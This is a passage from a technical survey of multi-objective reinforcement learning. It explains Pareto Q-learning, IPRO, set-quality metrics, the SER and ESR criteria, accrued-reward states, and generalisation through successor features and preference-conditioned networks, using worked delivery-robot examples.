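Inner-loop methods change the learning algorithm so that one run produces many policies. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, introduced Pareto Q-learning, which stores a set of undominated vectors for each action in each state. In a deterministic environment, the update for action $a$ in state $s$ is

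$$Q_{\text{set}}(s,a) = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\text{ND}\Big(\bigcup_{a'} Q_{\text{set}}(s',a')\Big)$$

where ND removes dominated vectors, and the discount and the reward apply to every vector that remains.

Suppose an action earns (1, 0) and leads to a state with two actions, "left" and "right". The set for "left" is {(10, 0), (4, 4)} and the set for "right" is {(0, 10), (3, 3)}. The agent pools the four vectors and drops (3, 3), which (4, 4) dominates. It multiplies the others by $\gamma = 0.9$ and adds the reward, which gives {(10, 0), (4.6, 3.6), (1, 9)}. The set keeps (4.6, 3.6) although no weighted sum would select it.

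To carry out one of these plans, the agent has to keep track of which vector it is pursuing. If the target is (4.6, 3.6), the agent takes the action, subtracts the reward of (1, 0) and divides by 0.9. The result is (4, 4), which belongs to "left", so it goes left.

The sets can grow very fast. If an agent chooses between rewards of (3, 0) and (0, 3) at every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, every sequence of choices gives a different return vector, but the two components always add up to the same total, so no vector dominates another. After 10 steps there are 1,024 vectors to store, and after 20 more than a million. Random transitions make this worse, because a plan must then cover each possible next state. If an action can lead to either of two states with three vectors each, there are nine combinations to consider.

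Hayes and colleagues mention a later method, Pareto DQN, that made a first attempt to replace the tables with neural networks.

### IPRO searches by elimination

Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO) goes back to training one policy at a time, but it can reach the concave parts of the front that weighted sums miss. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) start with a box that must contain the whole front and remove parts of the box until little or nothing is left. At each step, the algorithm picks a point in the box, called the referent, and runs a subroutine called a Pareto oracle. The oracle must find a policy that beats the referent on every objective and that no other policy beats on every objective. If no policy beats the referent on every objective, the oracle must report this.

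For the delivery robot with fixed routes, IPRO first maximises each objective separately and finds A and C. The box then runs from (0, 0) to (10, 10).

1. IPRO calls the oracle with the referent (0, 0), and the oracle finds B. Any undiscovered policy must now be worth at most 4 on one of the objectives. The possible locations shrink to two rectangles, with upper corners at (4, 10) and (10, 4).
2. The next referent is (4, 0). No route is better than this on both objectives, so IPRO closes the rectangle below (10, 4).
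3. The same happens with the referent (0, 4), and the search is complete.

The upper corners also bound the error at every step. After step 1, each corner is within 4 units of A or C on every objective, so for any policy not yet found, either A or C is at most 4 units worse on every objective.

The oracle can find B because Röpke and colleagues use a version of Chebyshev scalarisation instead of a plain weighted sum. It maximises the smallest improvement over the referent, plus a small multiple of the total improvement. With the referent at (0, 0), the smallest improvement is 4 for B and 0 for A and C. The oracle can also treat the referent as a set of minimum requirements and maximise the sum of the objectives subject to them.

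Röpke and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance above zero, IPRO finishes after finitely many oracle calls, and every Pareto-optimal vector is then within that tolerance of one it has found. The worst-case number of calls grows quickly with the number of objectives. With a box 10 units wide and a tolerance of 1, the limit is 19 calls for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four.

The guarantee covers any class of policies, but only if the oracle is correct. For deterministic policies with memory, the oracle's task is NP-hard, and in practice a neural network approximates it. If the network had missed B in step 1, IPRO would have closed the whole box and reported an error of zero when the true error was 6. Röpke and colleagues add a procedure that repairs the search when a later policy contradicts an earlier failure, but it would not help here because the search would end before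 finding another policy.

They tested IPRO with three learning algorithms on three benchmarks, with five runs each. PPO and A2C adjust a policy directly, and DQN is a neural version of Q-learning. The table shows how far the final set was from the worst-covered point on the front (lower is better). GPI-LS uses weighted sums, and Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) learn many policies at once but assume a deterministic environment.

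| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |

GPI-LS did best on Minecart, which has a convex front by design, and did badly on Deep Sea Treasure, which has a concave one. IPRO's results depended heavily on the algorithm inside the oracle, as expected from the guarantee. IPRO also tended to need more training data than methods that learn many policies at once.

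### Scoring a set of policies

Most comparisons use hypervolume. Each value vector $\mathbf{v}$ in a set $S$ spans a box from the reference point $\mathbf{z}$, and the hypervolume is the volume that the boxes cover together:

$$\text{HV}(S,\mathbf{z}) = \text{volume}\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v}\in S}[\mathbf{z},\mathbf{v}]\Big)$$

Suppose one algorithm finds routes A and C and another finds only B, and the reference point is (−1, −1). The box for A is 11 wide and 1 high, and the box for C is 1 wide and 11 high. They share one square unit, so together they cover 11 + 11 − 1 = 21. The box for B measures 5 by 5 and covers 25, so the second algorithm wins. Moving the reference point to (−2, −2) reverses the result, and so does measuring care on a scale half as long:

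| Reference point | Care scale | A and C | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 to 10 | 21 | 25 |
| (−2, −2) | 0 to 10 | 44 | 36 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 to 5 | 16 | 15 |
| (−1, −0.5) | 0 to 5 | 10.5 | 12.5 |

In the last row, the reference point shrinks along with the care scale, so both areas are half their original size and the ranking is the same as at the start. Rescaling an objective therefore doesn't change the ranking if the reference point is rescaled with it, but normalising the rewards and keeping an old reference point can change which method ranks first.

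A distant reference point also favours extreme policies, because their long, thin boxes gain the most width. Hypervolume can reward policies that no user in the relevant class would choose. With the reference point at (−1, −1), adding B to A and C raises the hypervolume from 21 to 37, although a user whose utility is a weighted sum of the objectives gains nothing.

Sparsity measures the gaps between solutions. For each of the $m$ objectives, we sort the values in the set, square the gaps between neighbours and add them up:

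$$\text{Sp}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|-1}\big(\tilde S_j(i+1)-\tilde S_j(i)\big)^2$$

Here $\tilde S_j(i)$ is the $i$-th value in the sorted list for objective $j$. Lower sparsity is better. The three routes together have a sparsity of 52, while A and C alone have a sparsity of 200. But two nearly identical policies at (4, 4) and (4.1, 3.9) have a sparsity of 0.02, so low sparsity indicates a good set only if the set also covers the front.

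The expected utility metric is closer to what users care about. It assumes a probability distribution over utility functions, lets each user take the best policy in the set, and averages the results:

$$\text{EUM}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\pi\in S} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\Big]$$

If users' utilities are weighted sums of the two objectives and every weight is equally likely, A and C together score 7.5 and B alone scores 4. If every user's utility is the lower of the two objective values, A and C score 0 and B still scores 4. The scores therefore depend heavily on the chosen distribution, but at least it is an explicit assumption about people, unlike a reference point. The scores also depend on the objectives' units. Under equally likely weights, route A alone averages 5 and a policy worth (0, 9) averages 4.5, but doubling the care scale raises that policy's average to 9.

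When Hayes and colleagues trained policies for a simulated reservoir, one training iteration almost doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%. They also warn that all these scores may rest on inaccurate value estimates, and recommend evaluating each policy again separately before anyone chooses from the set. This matters especially for methods that keep every undominated result, since a mediocre policy with one lucky estimate can enter the set and push out a better one.

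### Populations of robot policies

Exact tables are infeasible for simulated robots, and training a separate policy for every weight vector takes a lot of computation. Population methods instead train several policies side by side and keep an archive of the undominated ones. In PGMORL (Xu and colleagues, 2020), a model fitted to earlier training data predicts how each policy would improve under different weights. The algorithm trains the most promising pairs of policies and weights, adds the results to the population and repeats. It then groups similar policies and interpolates between their network parameters to fill in the Pareto front, as Hayes and colleagues describe. The MORL/D framework (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2024) treats such methods as combinations of interchangeable parts, including the scalarisation function, the rule for choosing weights and the sharing of data between neighbouring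 policies.

The prediction model can be wrong, and Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, replace it with a calculation. Each objective has a gradient $\mathbf{g}_i$, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to improve that objective fastest. They choose the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf{g}_i \Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{with } \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

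For a policy with two parameters and gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1), equal weights give the direction (0.5, 0.5), which improves the first objective and leaves the second unchanged. The minimisation gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and the direction (0.2, 0.6), which improves both at the same rate. If the shortest combination is zero, no small step improves every objective. The policy may then be Pareto-optimal, or training may be stuck at a policy that is not.

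This step pushes policies towards the front but does not spread them along it. Hu and Luo therefore divide the space of returns into sectors and pick one of the best policies at random from each. Later in training they also look for the largest gaps in the front and train the policies on either side towards each other.

PA2D-MORL had the highest hypervolume on all seven robot tasks, averaged over six runs each. On Walker2d it reached 5.74 million, against 4.85 million for PGMORL. On HalfCheetah the two were nearly equal, at 5.79 and 5.78 million, and PGMORL had slightly lower sparsity. The gap-filling step accounts for much of PA2D-MORL's even coverage, since sparsity on Walker2d was about 13 times higher without it. PA2D-MORL still trains on weighted sums, so it cannot reliably aim for a dent in the front, though it can keep a policy from one if training happens to pass through it.

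### Faster training in 2026

PGMORL stores a separate network for each policy, which can require thousands of networks when there are three or more objectives. *MO-Playground* provides a set of robot environments and an algorithm, MORLAX, that trains a single network to produce the parameters of a policy for any weight vector. MORLAX simulates thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. The table compares it with AMOR, which also uses a graphics processor, and HYPER-MORL, which runs its simulations on an ordinary processor. All three ran on the same desktop computer, and each time is how long the algorithm took to reach the lowest of the three final hypervolumes.

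| Task | MORLAX | AMOR | HYPER-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 144 s | 54 s | 4,955 s |
| Walker | 143 s | 1,420 s | 4,454 s |
| Ant | 506 s | 1,772 s | 13,339 s |
| Hopper | 53 s | 1,013 s | 12,728 s |
| Humanoid | 92 s | 1,365 s | 25,050 s |

MORLAX was 26 to 271 times faster than HYPER-MORL and up to 19 times faster than AMOR, although AMOR was faster on Cheetah. The largest ratios are partly due to a low target. On Humanoid, HYPER-MORL's final hypervolume was about a seventh of MORLAX's, and MORLAX took 31 minutes to reach its own best result. HYPER-MORL still had the best score there for even spacing, a measure similar to sparsity, so such a score can be misleading by itself. Most of MORLAX's speed advantage comes from parallel simulation, and the rest comes from changes to the algorithm. On Cheetah, it processed 22.8 times as many steps per second as HYPER-MORL and reached the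 target 34.4 times sooner.

The same software trained policies for a simulated humanoid robot, BRUCE, with six objectives in about 2 hours and 11 minutes. AMOR took five days for seven objectives, on a different robot and task. At this speed, an engineer can revise the objectives and recompute the whole set several times in a day. The engineer can also use the set to correct assumptions about which objectives conflict. For example, BRUCE walked faster and more efficiently when it swung its arms than when it held them rigid.

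MORLAX learns from weighted sums of the objectives, so finding policies in concave regions of the Pareto front still requires a slower method such as IPRO.

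## Utility of the average outcome or average utility of outcomes

A value vector is an average over many runs, so a user who ranks policies by their value vectors is judging average outcomes. If the utility function $u$ is non-linear, it matters whether the averaging happens before or after $u$ is applied. The scalarised expected return (SER) is the utility of the average return vector. The expected scalarised return (ESR) is the average, over runs, of the utility of each run's return vector $\mathbf{G}$:

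$$\text{SER}(\pi) = u\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

For a weighted sum the order makes no difference, because $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{G}]$. It does make a difference if the delivery robot's utility is the lower of its two scores, min(speed, care):

| Policy | Returns of single runs | SER | ESR |
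|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Always C | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| A or C by fair coin | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |

The coin flip has the highest utility under SER, at 5. Under ESR its utility is 0, because every delivery fails completely on one objective, and B is best with 4. The coin flip's value vector still dominates B's, so a Pareto front computed from value vectors can leave out the best policy under ESR.

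Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* that ESR never exceeds SER when the utility function is concave. The minimum is concave, so a policy can have a high SER and a low ESR. For convex functions, ESR is never lower than SER. If the utility were the higher of the two scores, for example, the coin flip would have an SER of 5 and an ESR of 10. A policy whose return is the same in every run has equal SER and ESR.

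### Which criterion fits

SER suits decisions that repeat often enough for the actual results to come close to the average. A firm whose robot drives the same route every day can reasonably use SER if it cares about average speed and average damage. ESR suits outcomes that somebody lives through once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who undergoes a treatment once and so cannot benefit from a good average. Repetition alone does not settle the choice, because a customer who orders one parcel experiences only one delivery, however many the robot makes.

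The distinction also matters with a single objective. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mining company that pays a penalty if it delivers less than its contracts require. The company pays the penalty for a bad run even if its average output is high.

Utility can also apply to each reward as it arrives. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits obstacles. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many gentle bumps do not add up to one violent crash. Since the utility of each reward is a single number, the problem is an ordinary single-reward one.

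They argue that one task can involve several of these timescales. In their example, three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxin, and the schedule should limit each worker's dose per day (to 25), per month (to 400) and on average over many months. An algorithm that optimised daily utility kept the workers on the tasks that matched their skills. This met the daily limit, but the stated doses add up to about 525 a month for the most skilled worker. An ESR algorithm rotated the workers and held all three near 400. An SER algorithm protected two workers by shifting exposure to the least experienced one.

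The difference between the last two schedules is weak evidence about the criteria. The monthly utility is about 0.5 for a worker at the dose limit of 400, so three workers near the limit total about 1.5. Giving the least experienced worker the most toxic task every day totals nearly 2, because the other two stay well below the limit. Doses vary little from month to month, so this holds under both ESR and SER. The ESR algorithm therefore had not found the ESR optimum, and the unpleasant schedule results from a utility that adds up the workers' safety. With these numbers, the daily and monthly limits do conflict.

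### Why the best action depends on past rewards

Q-learning and its relatives rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state:

$$V(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big]$$

With a linear utility, earlier rewards can be left out when comparing options, because they add the same amount to the utility of each. With a non-linear utility, such as Chebyshev scalarisation, they can change which option is best, because $u(\text{past}+\text{future})$ does not generally equal $u(\text{past})+u(\text{future})$.

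Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, illustrate this with a two-step example in which utility is the smaller of the two objectives' total rewards. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between the same two rewards. If it remembers what it received, it can pick the other reward and always finish with (4, 4), for an ESR of 4. If it sees only the current state, it picks the same reward again half the time, which gives a utility of 0, so its ESR is 2. Under SER the agent does not need memory here, because choosing at random with equal probability at the second step gives an average return of (4, 4) and so an SER of 4.

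The remedy is again to add the accrued reward, $\mathbf{R}$, and the time to the state. With $t$ steps left out of a total of $T$, Peng and colleagues prove that a modified Bellman equation then holds for ESR:

$$V(s,\mathbf{R},t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\ \mathbf{R}+\gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbf{r}(s,a),\ t-1\big), \qquad V(s,\mathbf{R},0)=u(\mathbf{R})$$

The utility function enters only at the end, when the total $\mathbf{R}$ is complete.

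*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the agent at each step for the change in utility, $u(\mathbf{R}+\mathbf{r})-u(\mathbf{R})$. Over an undiscounted run, these rewards add up to the utility of the total return. In the two-step example, the minimum stays at 0 after the first step, so the agent earns nothing, and the right choice at the second step earns 4. Existing single-reward algorithms, including those that learn from a fixed dataset, can then learn the policy.

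Adding accrued reward requires a larger table, and Vamplew and Foale point out another problem that earlier work had overlooked. A policy that depends on accrued reward needs rewards for as long as it operates, whereas an ordinary policy needs them only during training. Engineers who measure rewards with thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment during training may be unable to install that equipment wherever the robot works.

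Vamplew and Foale suggest fitting a reward model to the training data and using its predictions after deployment. Even a perfectly fitted model can lead the agent to choose badly. In the two-step example, the model would predict the average, (2, 2), for the first step, whichever reward the agent had actually received. The agent would again choose wrongly half the time and average 2. If a different first action led to a guaranteed total of (3, 3), the agent should take it and score 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with the predicted rewards from the start if the true rewards will be unavailable after deployment.

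### Approximating the best policy under ESR

A program can solve the modified equation backwards from the last step, but discounted rewards can add up to a huge number of totals. Peng and colleagues' algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), therefore rounds each component of the accrued reward down to a multiple of a step size $\alpha$. It requires known transition probabilities and non-random rewards between 0 and 1.

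The guarantee also requires a utility function without jumps. For any permitted error $\epsilon$, there must be a distance $\delta$ such that two totals closer than $\delta$ differ in utility by less than $\epsilon$. The minimum satisfies this, but a hard threshold does not. With $d$ objectives and $\alpha = \delta/(Td)$, Peng and colleagues prove that RAVI's policy has an ESR within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, and that the running time is at most proportional to

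$$|S|^2\,|A|\,\left(\frac{d\,T^2}{\delta}\right)^{d}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The time is polynomial in both, whereas checking every possible history would take time exponential in the number of steps. It is still exponential in the number of objectives.

The bound requires fine rounding even for small problems. For the minimum of two objectives over 100 steps, guaranteeing an error below 1 requires rounding to 0.005, which gives 400 million possible accrued rewards for each state. Peng and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ in their main experiments, which gives about 10,000.

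They tested RAVI on a taxi serving two to five queues of passengers and on a scavenging game, with 22 combinations of task and utility function. RAVI had the highest average ESR in 19 of them. With five queues and the geometric mean as the utility, RAVI scored 2.31, the best rival scored 1.18, and a weighted sum scored 0 because it left at least one queue unserved. RAVI's clearest loss was with two queues and the minimum as the utility, where it scored 3.00 and a policy that switched between the queues at fixed intervals scored 4.07. The optimum should be at least 4.07, so RAVI was probably about a quarter short of it, perhaps because of the coarse rounding. Both environments are deterministic, so the experiments test RAVI's use of accrued reward but not its performance when outcomes are random.

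### Learning the spread of returns

An average return vector does not contain enough information to compute ESR, so distributional methods learn the probabilities of different returns instead. They have to learn the joint distribution across objectives. For example, one policy might return (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, while another returns (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal probability. Each objective has the same distribution under both policies, but if utility is the minimum of the two returns, the first policy has an ESR of 0 and the second has an ESR of 5.

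Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, train a network that, for each action, assigns a probability to every point on a grid of possible future return vectors. To choose an action, the agent adds the accrued reward to each grid point, applies the utility function and averages the results, weighted by the probabilities. In a small test where an action led to one of two equally likely outcomes, the network estimated their probabilities at 0.52 and 0.48.

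Because the network learns from stored experience, several learners with different utility functions can share the same data. Chouaki and colleagues trained five at once on Fruit Tree Navigation, in which the agent descends a binary tree to collect a reward vector at a leaf. The five shared 500,000 steps, while two policy-based methods, EUPG and MOCAC, had a million steps for each utility function. The shared run had the best or joint best result on three functions and the worst on the other two.

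The grid limits the method to a few objectives. With 11 points per objective, it has 121 points for two objectives, 1,331 for three and nearly 1.8 million for six. The experiments used at most three of Fruit Tree Navigation's six objectives. Storing the distribution is also unnecessary when the utility function is fixed, since RAVI stores only an expected utility for each accrued reward. Distributions are more useful when the utility function or criterion has not been chosen. Mertens and colleagues describe a set of policies that Röpke and others introduced in 2023. The set is selected by comparing return distributions, and in theory it contains every optimal policy under both SER and ESR.

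### Why local choices can miss the SER optimum

Accrued reward does not solve the problem for SER when transitions are random. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, show this with Space Traders, in which an agent flies to another planet with a shipment and returns with the payment. It wants the shortest average time that still gives at least an 88% chance of completing the whole trip. Each leg offers three ways to travel:

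| Way to travel | Outward: chance of success, average time | Return: chance of success, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

The best deterministic policy flies out directly and returns indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average, since only nine trips in ten reach the return leg.

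Q-learning arrives at a different policy. On the far planet, the direct return has a 90% chance of success, which meets the threshold, and it is faster than the indirect one, so the agent chooses it. Given that return, flying out directly would have an overall success chance of 81% and teleporting 76.5%, so only the indirect outward route meets the threshold. The resulting policy also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units, so the best policy dominates it.

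The mistake comes from evaluating the return leg on its own. Whether a 90% chance of success is good enough there depends on how often trips fail on the way out. An agent that has reached the far planet has no record of those failures, because its accrued success reward is 0 whichever way it came. Switching to ESR would not help, because the threshold would then apply to every trip, and only the completely safe policy, at 22 units, would satisfy it.

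Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, tested three remedies, with 20 runs of 20,000 trips for each:

1. They changed the reward so that a failed trip costs −1 on the success objective, and rescaled the threshold to 0.76. An agent that flew out directly now reaches the far planet with an average accrued reward of −0.1. The direct return adds 0.8 on average, for a total of 0.7, which misses the threshold. The indirect return adds 1 and meets it.
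2. MOSS, a new algorithm, records how often the agent reaches each state and the average return of the trips that never get there. It includes those trips when it evaluates an action.
3. The agent commits to one of the nine complete policies before each trip and learns only the value of each policy.

The table shows how many runs ended with the best deterministic policy. Some of the counts for a constant learning rate come from the 2024 preprint of the same title.

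| Method | Constant learning rate | Learning rate reduced to zero | Modified environment, rate reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 1 | 0 | not applicable |
| Penalty for failure | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| MOSS | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Choice among whole policies | 14 | at least 19 | at least 19 |

Each of the first two remedies failed in a modified environment. The penalty stopped working when Ding and colleagues added an intermediate state on the direct outward route, because the accrued reward on arrival was again 0. MOSS failed when they swapped the travel times of the two legs, because its statistics included exploratory trips and so underestimated how often the agent's intended policy would reach the far planet. Choosing among whole policies worked in every version, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With three actions in each of 20 states,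 there are about 3.5 billion policies.

The learning rate mattered because of the hard threshold. At a constant rate, a few lucky trips could push the estimated success of flying directly both ways from 81% to above 88%, and the agent would briefly rank one of the worst policies first. Reducing the rate removed most of this noise, and all 20 runs of standard Q-learning then settled on the same wrong policy.

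These results concern one very small problem and one utility function, and are best read as counterexamples. They do not affect Q-learning with weighted sums. Ding and colleagues recommend trying methods that adjust the policy as a whole.

Kim and colleagues' AETDICE avoids local choices by optimising how often the agent takes each action in each state. Value vectors are linear in these frequencies, so maximising a concave utility under SER is a convex optimisation problem, in which any local optimum is global. The goal in Space Traders is also a convex problem when randomisation is allowed. The best policy teleports out on 80% of trips, flies out indirectly on the rest, and always returns indirectly. It meets the 88% threshold exactly and takes 11.2 time units on average, compared with 14.5 for the best deterministic policy. The problem remains harder if the user requires a deterministic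 policy.

AETDICE also handles objectives that combine the two criteria, in the form $h(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{G})])$. The function $\mathbf{f}$ computes one or more utilities for each run, and $h$ combines their averages. SER is the case where $\mathbf{f}$ leaves the return vector unchanged, and ESR is the case where $h$ is a plain sum. Daily utilities, like those in the toxin example, can be added as components of the reward. However, AETDICE requires $h$ to be concave, and the S-shaped curve that Mertens and colleagues apply to average doses is not concave.

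## Generalising to new weightings and new environments

After training, the delivery robot may face new weights, a new environment or a new objective. A customer may want a balance of speed and care that the robot never trained for, the streets may ice over, or its owner may begin to care about battery wear, which nobody measured during training. These are different problems, and solving one does not solve the others. A zero-shot test gives the agent no new data after the change, while a few-shot test lets it learn from a small amount first.

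### Successor features

New weights are the easiest of these changes to handle. Successor features rest on the assumption that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of measured features $\boldsymbol\phi$, such as progress and smoothness:

$$r(s,a) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\phi(s,a)$$

The features stay the same from task to task and only the weights change. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

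$$\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\boldsymbol\phi_1 + \gamma\,\boldsymbol\phi_2 + \gamma^2\boldsymbol\phi_3 + \dots \mid s,a\right]$$

Sums and averages are linear, so the weights can move outside the expectation:

$$Q^{\pi}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\phi_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\phi_2 + \dots \mid s,a\right] = \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$$

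The agent learns $\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi}$ much as Q-learning learns values, by moving each estimate towards $\boldsymbol\phi + \gamma\,\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))$. It can then score the policy under new weights, including negative ones, with one multiplication per feature and no new experience. If the features are the objectives, $\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi}$ is the policy's value vector, computed separately for each state and first action.

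### Generalised policy improvement

Successor features give the score of an old policy under new weights, but the agent still needs a good policy for those weights. Generalised policy improvement builds one from a stored collection $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest score under any stored policy:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\; \max_i\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

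Suppose the robot has stored route A, worth (10, 0), and route C, worth (0, 10), and a customer asks for weights of (0.7, 0.3). A scores 7 and C scores 3, so the robot sets off along A. If it had to finish the route it started, this would be no more than picking from a list. But suppose the two routes cross at a square, where the robot can change from one to the other. Leaving out discounting, the values divide as follows:

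| Route | Depot to square | Square to customer | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 0) | (2, 0) | (10, 0) |
| C | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 10) |

At the square, the rest of A scores 1.4 and the rest of C scores 1.5, so the robot switches to C. The whole trip is worth (8, 5) and scores 7.1, which is better than either stored route.

With exact successor features, the new policy is never worse than any stored one, whatever the starting state. Let $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the highest stored score for each action. Suppose the agent takes the best action under $Q_{\max}$ once, then follows the stored policy with the highest score for that action. It does at least as well as if it had followed any stored policy throughout, because no action has a higher stored score. The same argument applies at each later step, so repeating the choice never lowers the value. In the limit, the agent follows the new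 policy at every step.

The new policy may not be the best, though. At weights of (0.45, 0.55), A scores 4.5 and C scores 5.5 at the depot, so the robot takes C and stays on it. Starting on A and switching at the square would have scored 6.35, but the robot doesn't find this route because at the depot it compares only complete stored routes. Training one more policy at equal weights, the corner weight between A and C, would find this (8, 5) trip, and the three policies would then cover all weights. GPI-LS, which was compared with IPRO earlier, combines generalised policy improvement with this kind of search over corner weights.

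### Objectives that nobody recorded

Now suppose the owner wants to protect the battery. The robot can drive route A in two ways, both worth (10, 0), but one causes 6 units of battery wear and the other causes 2. Every weighting of speed and care gives both ways the same score, so no choice of weights can express the owner's preference.

The exception is an objective that is a weighted sum of the recorded features. If each point of speed always caused 0.4 units of wear, the owner could account for wear by lowering the weight on speed. If the relationship is only approximate, with an error of at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy's score can be wrong by up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 per step can therefore add up to 1.

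Installing a wear sensor solves part of the problem. The engineers can run the stored policies again, measure wear and add a third component to $\boldsymbol\psi$ without changing the policies. Generalised policy improvement can then take wear into account, but only by recombining behaviour the agent learned without considering wear. If the stored policies all accelerate hard, the agent still has to learn a gentler way to drive.

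### One network for all weights

A collection of separate policies becomes unwieldy when there are many objectives. An alternative is a preference-conditioned policy, a single network that takes the weights as an input. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) trained such a network with an algorithm called Envelope. The network estimates a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$, the return on each objective if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible for the weights $\mathbf{w}$.

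Earlier networks of this kind learned about each weighting separately. Suppose the agent is learning for weights of (0.7, 0.3), has just received a reward of (1, 0), and reaches a state where the network's best estimate for those weights is (4, 4). At $\gamma = 0.9$, the ordinary target is (1, 0) + 0.9 × (4, 4) = (4.6, 3.6). But the network may already have learned, while training on weights of (0.9, 0.1), that (10, 0) is possible from the same state. Under the current weights, (10, 0) scores 7 and (4, 4) scores only 4. Envelope therefore searches over other weightings as well as actions:

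$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) \in \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w}')$$

The target is now (10, 0). The search resembles generalised policy improvement, with the other weightings in place of the stored policies, but Envelope uses the search to train the network rather than to choose actions after training.

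Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update converges to the right utility for every weighting. Each repetition reduces the largest error in utility to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. The vectors may still differ where two policies tie, as A and C do at equal weights. The proof does not cover the practical algorithm, which searches only a sampled batch of weightings and uses a neural network. This algorithm also reuses each recorded step with many weightings, since changing the weights does not alter what happened in the environment.

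In 2019, Envelope's clearest advantage was on Fruit Tree Navigation with six objectives and 64 optimal leaves. It reached a coverage score of 0.987 out of 1, compared with 0.914 for the same kind of network trained on one weighting at a time. The score combines the share of optimal solutions that the agent found and the share of its solutions that were optimal. Both methods did worse with 128 leaves.

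These tests supplied the new weights directly, so they were zero-shot. Yang and colleagues also ran a few-shot test in which the agent saw only a single reward and had to find the hidden weights by trying different inputs to the fixed network. Each hidden task rewarded only one objective. On the fruit tree, 15 episodes were enough for the agent to put at least 75% of the weight on the right nutrient. The results in Super Mario Bros. were much weaker, even after 100 episodes. In two of the five tasks, the agent gave the most weight to the wrong objective, favouring survival when the task rewarded saving time and coins when it rewarded defeating enemies.

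### Kubo and colleagues' algorithm

Envelope handles only weighted sums. Kubo and colleagues train a network on smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, for which, as the section on scalarisation functions explained, the best value vector changes continuously with the weights. Their algorithm, Concave Mirror Descent Policy Iteration (CMDPI), replaces the non-linear problem with a series of weighted sums:

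1. It computes the value vector of the current policy.
2. It takes the gradient of the utility at that vector, which measures how much a small gain on each objective would help now, and uses the gradient as temporary weights.
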